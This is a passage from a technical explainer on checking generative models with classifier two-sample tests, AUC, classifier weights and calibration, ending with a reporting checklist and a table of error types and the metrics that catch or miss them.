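Reports often reduce the classifier's results to the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random real sample a higher score than a random generated one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the missing cluster, even an ideal classifier has an AUC of only about 0.505, because the other 99 percent of real samples are no easier to recognize. The AUC therefore dilutes a rare error, as EMD and KS do. However, nearly all the samples with the highest weights would be real values around 6.

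*How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks* (Das, Favaro and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with the simulated jets from the study by Kansal and colleagues, in which two classifiers had done no better than chance on a missing tail. Das and colleagues made an altered set by removing all jets above a certain mass. They trained a classifier five times on 100,000 jets from the altered set and 100,000 from the original, and combined 25 versions saved during training. The AUC was again close to 0.5, but the weights had a long upper tail that contained only jets from the original set, and these were the heavy jets missing from the altered one.

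This method works only if the classifier is good enough to learn the difference. A weak classifier may find no difference even when the model is poor, especially if the rare group supplies only 20 training examples. Das and colleagues recommend checking the classifier's calibration. About 70 percent of the samples to which it gives a 70 percent chance of being real should be real. They also suggest checking whether weighting the generated samples by w makes them match the real ones more closely, though no weight can restore a region where the model produces no samples.

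A classifier can also distinguish real data from generated data by a trivial difference. If real hospital stays are in whole days and generated ones have decimals, it can separate the two sets perfectly without learning anything about rare patients. The evaluator should round the generated stays to whole days and retrain the classifier.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) also suggests using a classifier two-sample test to compare the generated samples with the model's training data, and then with real data that the model never saw. The results should be similar. If the generated samples are much harder to distinguish from the training data than from the unseen data, the model has probably copied some of its training examples.

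### What to report

A reader can judge a score much better if the report includes:

- the purpose of the generated data, the rare regions that matter for it, and the real and generated counts in each
- the number of samples in each set after any cleaning, since Räisä and colleagues found that dataset size affected every nearest-neighbor measure they tested, many of them even at around 10,000 samples
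- the units and scaling of each variable, or the feature network and software for images
- settings such as k, the tail threshold or the regularization strength ε
- a real-real baseline, the variation between repeated samples and, when comparing training methods, the variation between training runs
- separate results for realism and coverage, with examples of the generated samples farthest from real data and the real samples farthest from generated data
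- a comparison with real data kept out of training, and a check for copying

No single score catches every kind of error. The table assumes enough samples for each method to work.

| Error | Checks that usually catch it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shifted slightly | EMD and KS on each column; FID | Coverage; Chamfer distances |
| Small group missing | Region count; coverage within the group; classifier weights | EMD; KS; FID if the group is nearby; overall coverage; AUC |
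| Tail cut short | Count beyond a threshold; Anderson-Darling; classifier weights | KS; AUC |
| Too few extreme cases, but with the right spread | Count beyond a threshold | Tail-restricted Wasserstein distance |
| False samples between clusters | Count in the gap; Chamfer-Fidelity with few variables | EMD; KS; Anderson-Darling |
| Groups in the wrong proportions | Count for each group; FID | Precision; recall; Chamfer distances |
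| Samples too similar within each group | Recall Entropy | Coverage |
| Wrong relationships between columns | dKS for pairs of columns; FID; classifier | EMD, KS and Anderson-Darling on separate columns; ECS |
| Wrong shape, but the right mean and covariance | EMD and KS on each column; ECS; ZID | FID |
| One wrong column among many | EMD and KS on each column; classifier | Precision; recall; density; coverage; both clipped versions |
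| Copied training data | Separate comparisons with training data and unseen real data | Any score that uses only the training data as its reference |
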